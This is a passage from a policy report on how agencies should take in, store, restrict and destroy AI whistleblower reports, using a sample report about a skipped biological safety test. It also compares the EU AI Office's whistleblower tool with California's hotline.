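| Post | Postmark, handwriting and, from some colour printers, tiny dots that identify the machine | Senders who distrust computers |

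The encrypted inbox is the best default because it lets the office ask an anonymous sender questions. An official who receives an anonymous letter about a skipped test can't ask which test it was. The inbox's drawback is that a sender who loses the login code loses contact with the office.

A secure channel can't protect a whistleblower whose employer is monitoring the device they use. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to whistleblowing under EU law, warn that employers may monitor work email and devices. They suggest that someone who has to preserve evidence photograph the screen with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, because the employer might detect a screenshot. The office should also turn off unnecessary logging on its own server, so that it has no record of internet addresses that someone could steal or demand in a lawsuit.

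Some reports will still arrive by ordinary email or reach the wrong official. Every employee should know to pass such a report to the intake staff without copying or discussing it, and then to ask them how to remove the original lawfully.

### Taking in less

The office should take reports in two stages to limit the files that could be leaked or obtained through a records request. The whistleblower first submits a description with no attachments, and an intake officer can then ask for particular pages. SB 53's rules for incident reports offer a model for the first stage. According to Counsel Stack, those reports need only four items, including a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

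For the sample report, the officer needs part (a), the statement that the company skipped a required safety test, and probably one or two of the internal messages in part (e) to show who decided to skip it. The training method in part (d) is not evidence that the test was skipped. The officer can also start work without the prompts in part (c), because the engineer can describe what kind of biological help the prompts drew out. These omissions would cut the 12 pages to about three.

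Collecting less material can also protect the engineer legally. Koivula and Koch explain that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, allows them to disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. An office that invites a European employee to upload everything could lead them to send material whose disclosure the directive doesn't protect.

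An agency with inspection powers can get whatever a report leaves out from the company. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that since August 2026 AI companies have had to answer the European AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An inspector with these powers can watch the company run its biological test and leave with a one-page finding, which is a government record, while the prompts stay on the company's computers.

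The main objection is that evidence can disappear. The company might delete its test records, and the engineer might lose access to them after being dismissed. One partial answer is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If the engineer sends the hash of the training document, investigators can later check whether the company has produced an unaltered copy. But a company that gives each employee a slightly different version could use the hash to identify whose copy it was, so the office should guard the hash as closely as the engineer's name.

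A hash doesn't help if the company destroys the only copy of the document. An agency should accept the pages it needs if it has no power to inspect the company or has good reason to expect the company to destroy them. It should never need model weights, and it can block them by limiting the size of uploads. A limit of 50 megabytes leaves plenty of room for documents but is far too small for a frontier model's weights.

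### Sorting and storing the report

One trained official should open a new report on a computer with no network connection, which also contains any malicious software in the attachments. The official gives the case a random number, since one like "X-2027-01" would reveal the company and the year. Then they divide the report among four places:

- **Standard storage** is a case system that meets the federal rules for moderate-impact systems and lets in only people on a list for that case.
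- **Restricted storage** is a separately encrypted folder with two or three named readers. The agency's ordinary IT administrators don't hold the key.
- **Offline storage** is an encrypted drive, kept in a safe and read only on a computer with no network connection. Two people must be present.
- **The identity file** holds the sender's name, contact details and login records, and the only list that links them to case numbers. It belongs on a different system from the report.

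Federal standards define a "high impact" system as one where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. A system holding the prompts might meet that definition. Some agencies already have high-impact systems or rooms for classified material. The office can usually borrow one of these rooms without classifying the pages, as long as everyone who needs to read them is allowed inside.

| Part of the sample report | Should the office take it? | Storage | Who may read it |
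|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Statement that the company skipped a required safety test | Yes | Standard, with the original in the identity file | The case's investigators, their supervisor, an agency lawyer and the inspector general |
| (b) Table of dangerous-capability results | Usually, though a summary may be enough | Restricted | The lead investigator and one AI specialist |
| (c) Prompts that drew out the capability | Only if the company can't or won't supply them | Offline | One biosecurity specialist, with a second official present |
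| (d) Description of the training method | No, unless the case is about the method | Offline | One AI specialist with no ties to a competitor |
| (e) Internal messages with names | Only those that show who made the decision | Identity file | The intake official and one lawyer; investigators get a retyped extract |

Only six people knew about the skipped test, so part (a) needs two versions. Investigators can work from a retyped page that leaves out how the engineer found out about it. If someone files a records request, the FOIA officer should read parts (c) and (d) at the offline computer instead of receiving copies.

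The system should log who opened each page and when, and someone outside the team should check the log every month. With three authorised readers and a complete log, anyone investigating a leak would at least have a short list of suspects. Records requests can also cover the logs, so the file names in them should reveal no more than the case numbers do.

### Keeping and destroying files

An office that finishes with the prompts can't simply shred them. Under the Federal Records Act, a federal agency may destroy records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and states have similar rules. A pending records request, lawsuit or investigation usually prevents destruction, even of dangerous material, which is another good reason for an office to take in less.

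The office should therefore ask for a schedule that sets different retention periods for different parts of a report. It might destroy the prompts and training method a year after the case closes, but keep part (a) and the record of what officials did about it for much longer. If it destroyed those as well, nobody could find out later that it had ignored a warning. The office can encrypt each part with its own key, so that destroying every copy of the key makes all copies of that part unreadable, including forgotten backups.

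### Using AI tools on a report

An official might paste a long report into a chatbot to get a summary. If the report is about the company that runs the chatbot, this sends the report to the accused. If a different AI company runs it, a competitor receives any training methods the report describes.

Article 16 of the Whistleblowing Directive allows only authorised staff to learn a whistleblower's identity, or details that could reveal it. EthicsPortal's blog post *Whistleblower reports do not belong inside an LLM* argues that an outside AI provider isn't authorised. This seems right when an office sends a report to a provider's servers without the whistleblower's consent. The argument is less convincing for a model that the office runs on its own offline computer, because no outsider receives anything.

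An offline model could translate a report, or look for phrases that might still identify the engineer after a human has redacted it. It would probably be weaker than the best commercial models, so a person should check its work. The office shouldn't give the model access to the identity file, or give any AI agent with an internet connection access to the reports.

Testing the prompts in part (c) creates the same problem. If officials type them into the company's public model, the company's logs will contain the exact prompts from its private test. Officials should use an isolated copy of a model, or wait until they can run the test openly at the company.

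### A plan for a leak

The office should write its breach plan before it accepts any reports, because the people it has to warn have conflicting interests. The whistleblower needs time to find a lawyer before the company learns anything. The company needs to know quickly if a rival may have its training method. If prompts from the report have leaked, any delay could endanger the public.

| Whom to tell | How fast | What to tell them |
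|---|---|---|
| The agency's security team, and CISA if the agency is federal | Within an hour of identifying the breach | Which system the intruder reached, but not what the report says |
| The engineer | The same day, before the company | Which pages leaked, whether they could identify the engineer, and how to reach a lawyer |
| Developers whose models might respond to leaked prompts | The same day | What they need to block the prompts, over a secure channel |
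| Other agencies that hold a copy | The same day | That they should check their own systems |
| The company, if its trade secrets leaked | Within three days | What leaked, but not how the office got it |
| The inspector general and Congress | Within seven days | A full account, without the engineer's name |

Federal incident-reporting guidelines set the one-hour limit, and federal law sets the seven-day limit for telling Congress about a major incident. The other limits are suggestions. Agencies may also have to notify people whose personal data leaked, but this duty might not cover a leaked page that names the engineer as a whistleblower. California's breach law for state agencies, for example, covers a name only in combination with certain other data, such as a Social Security number or medical information. The office should therefore promise in its intake notice to warn senders of a leak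 even if the law doesn't require it.

If only the engineer's name has leaked, the office shouldn't tell the company. If the prompts have leaked, it should send the same warning to every frontier developer, so that they can all block the prompts and the warning doesn't single out the one whose employee reported. A leaked training method is harder to handle because the company can't protect itself without a warning, but the warning reveals that the government had the document. The three-day delay gives the engineer time to prepare, though a shorter one would be fairer to the company if thieves are already selling the method.

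The office can reach an anonymous engineer only through the inbox, which may be the system that was breached. It should agree with the engineer in advance on a second way to make contact, such as through a lawyer. It can also post a notice on its website asking everyone who has ever used the portal to get in touch.

### How the European AI Office does it

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable AI models, runs the whistleblowing tool that opened in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)'s *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. AIWI gave limited advice on the tool's policies, so it is well informed but not quite neutral.

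According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. The sender can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving a name. Contractors and shareholders qualify as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People outside Europe can also use the tool, but the EU can't protect an engineer in California, for example, from being fired.

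AIWI reports that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and that the office needs the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office also chose to follow the confidentiality standards that the Whistleblowing Directive sets for national authorities. Pingen adds that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to decide within 14 whether it can handle the case, and to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Koivula and Koch explain that a whistleblower may be able to go public and keep legal protection under the directive if the authorities don't respond in time.

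When the Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it said certified encryption guaranteed "the highest level" of confidentiality, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Certification means that an auditor has checked a system against a standard, but the system could still be breached. The link in Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* shows that the tool runs on a commercial reporting platform. Outsiders should ask who holds the encryption keys, because reports could also leak from the host if it can read them. AIWI acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice.

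An engineer could also pick the wrong form, because the Commission has a second channel for complaints about AI systems that isn't anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, the office treats complaints confidentially and asks for consent before referring them to another authority. Anyone who might lose a job over a report should use the whistleblower tool.

### EU rules on confidentiality and public access

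Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. US agencies that receive AI reports have no equally concise rule covering both how much data they collect and how long they keep it.

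Article 78's protection of trade secrets does not cover cases under Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct in the general public interest. This exception is probably best read as shielding the person who reveals the misconduct, not as freeing the Commission to publish everything it receives. A journalist might still argue that a whistleblower's documents lose their protection under it.

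The public can still ask for the report. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's equivalent of FOIA, gives a right of access to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU, so an AI company's Irish subsidiary could file a request. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by 15 more. To refuse, it would have to rely on one of the regulation's exceptions, read together with Article 78.

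For the sample report, the Commission could withhold the prompts to protect public security and the names to protect privacy. Neither exception allows a requester to argue that the public interest outweighs the harm. The exceptions for commercial interests and investigations do allow that argument, so the Commission would have to consider it for the training method and the skipped test. FOIA's Exemption 4 does not require agencies to weigh the public interest. As written, EU law therefore gives the public a better chance of seeing part (a) and protects part (c) more firmly.

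The regulation also requires the Commission to consult outsiders about their documents before deciding on a request, unless it is clear whether the document should be released. An official who is sure that the training method is exempt can therefore refuse the request without alerting the company.

### California's hotline

The California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline is much older than SB 53 and takes calls about every industry. A blogger who called it for *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010) heard a recording about employees' rights, with an option at the end to press 1 to ask staff where to report. The recording quoted in the post contains no promise of confidentiality. The hotline may well have changed since, but its governing statute still describes a service that passes calls on to other agencies.

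| | European AI Office tool | California Attorney General's hotline |
|---|---|---|
| How a report arrives | Online, with documents | By phone |
| Questions to an anonymous sender | Through the inbox | No method in the statute |
| Who handles it | Three dedicated staff | The Attorney General's office, which must refer it to the appropriate authority |
| How long confidentiality lasts | No end date in the published commitments | "During the initial review" |
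| Source of the promise | Office policy, modelled on an EU directive | State law |
| Deadline for a reply | Seven working days to confirm receipt | None in the statute |

The hotline's one advantage is that its promise of confidentiality is law. *Labor Code section 1102.7*, as published by Public.Law, binds both the Attorney General and the agency that receives the referral. The AI Office's promise to limit who reads a report is mostly a policy, which it could presumably change.

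The duty to refer calls is a bigger problem for AI reports. It applies even without the caller's consent, and it is hard to say which authority would be appropriate. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A warning could pass through several offices, each with its own staff and email system, without reaching anyone who can use it.

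Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argues that SB 53 falls short of the European standard. This criticism is fair on anonymity and specialised staff, but SB 53 protects covered employee reports from records requests more simply than EU law does. California could combine the strengths of both by giving the Attorney General an anonymous inbox and naming a few staff to read the reports. AIWI expected the Attorney General's office to set up a channel in line with SB 53.

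### What tight access costs

Restricting access to reports can delay work on them. If the same two officials must both be present to open the offline drive, and each is available four days out of five, they can open it on only 64 percent of working days. Training a third official and requiring any two of the three raises this to about 90 percent, assuming their absences are unrelated. Three trained officials is therefore a sensible minimum, even though each additional official is another possible source of leaks.

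Strict separation can also hide patterns. If two engineers at different companies report the same dangerous shortcut, investigators who each see only one case may never notice the connection, so one senior official should read part (a) of every report. Locking part (a) in the safe with the prompts would be a worse mistake, because the people who could act on the warning might never see it.

Few agencies have both AI experts and secure rooms. Even the EU's AI Office is small for its job, with more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. A state attorney general will probably have far fewer and may have to borrow a specialist. The specialist should read the file where it is stored, since sending it would create another copy. Before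 getting access, the specialist should disclose any job with, shares in or job offer from an AI developer.

For an office with no specialist and no safe, the most realistic approach is to accept only descriptions and, if the sender consents, have a better-equipped agency take anything dangerous.

### How to judge a recipient from outside

An employee, a lawyer or a journalist can't inspect an agency's servers but can look for these signs:

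- The notice promises to protect the report's contents as well as the sender's name, and admits the exceptions.
- The office tells people what not to send.
- A sender can stay anonymous and still answer questions.
- The office can say how many people will read a report and whether it will ask before sharing the sender's identity.
- Someone on the staff, or on call, understands AI well enough to assess a warning. Ganz and Koch list this among their requirements for agencies.
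- The office sets deadlines for replying. Ganz and Koch write that the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen.
- It publishes how many reports it received, what became of them and how long they took, in a form too general to identify anyone.
- It has a written policy on deleting files, using AI tools and warning senders after a breach.

It is a bad sign if an office accepts documents only by ordinary email or promises absolute secrecy. An employee can partly test the office before sending documents by asking it a general question from a personal device, without naming any company. If nobody answers within a few weeks, the office probably isn't ready to receive the documents.
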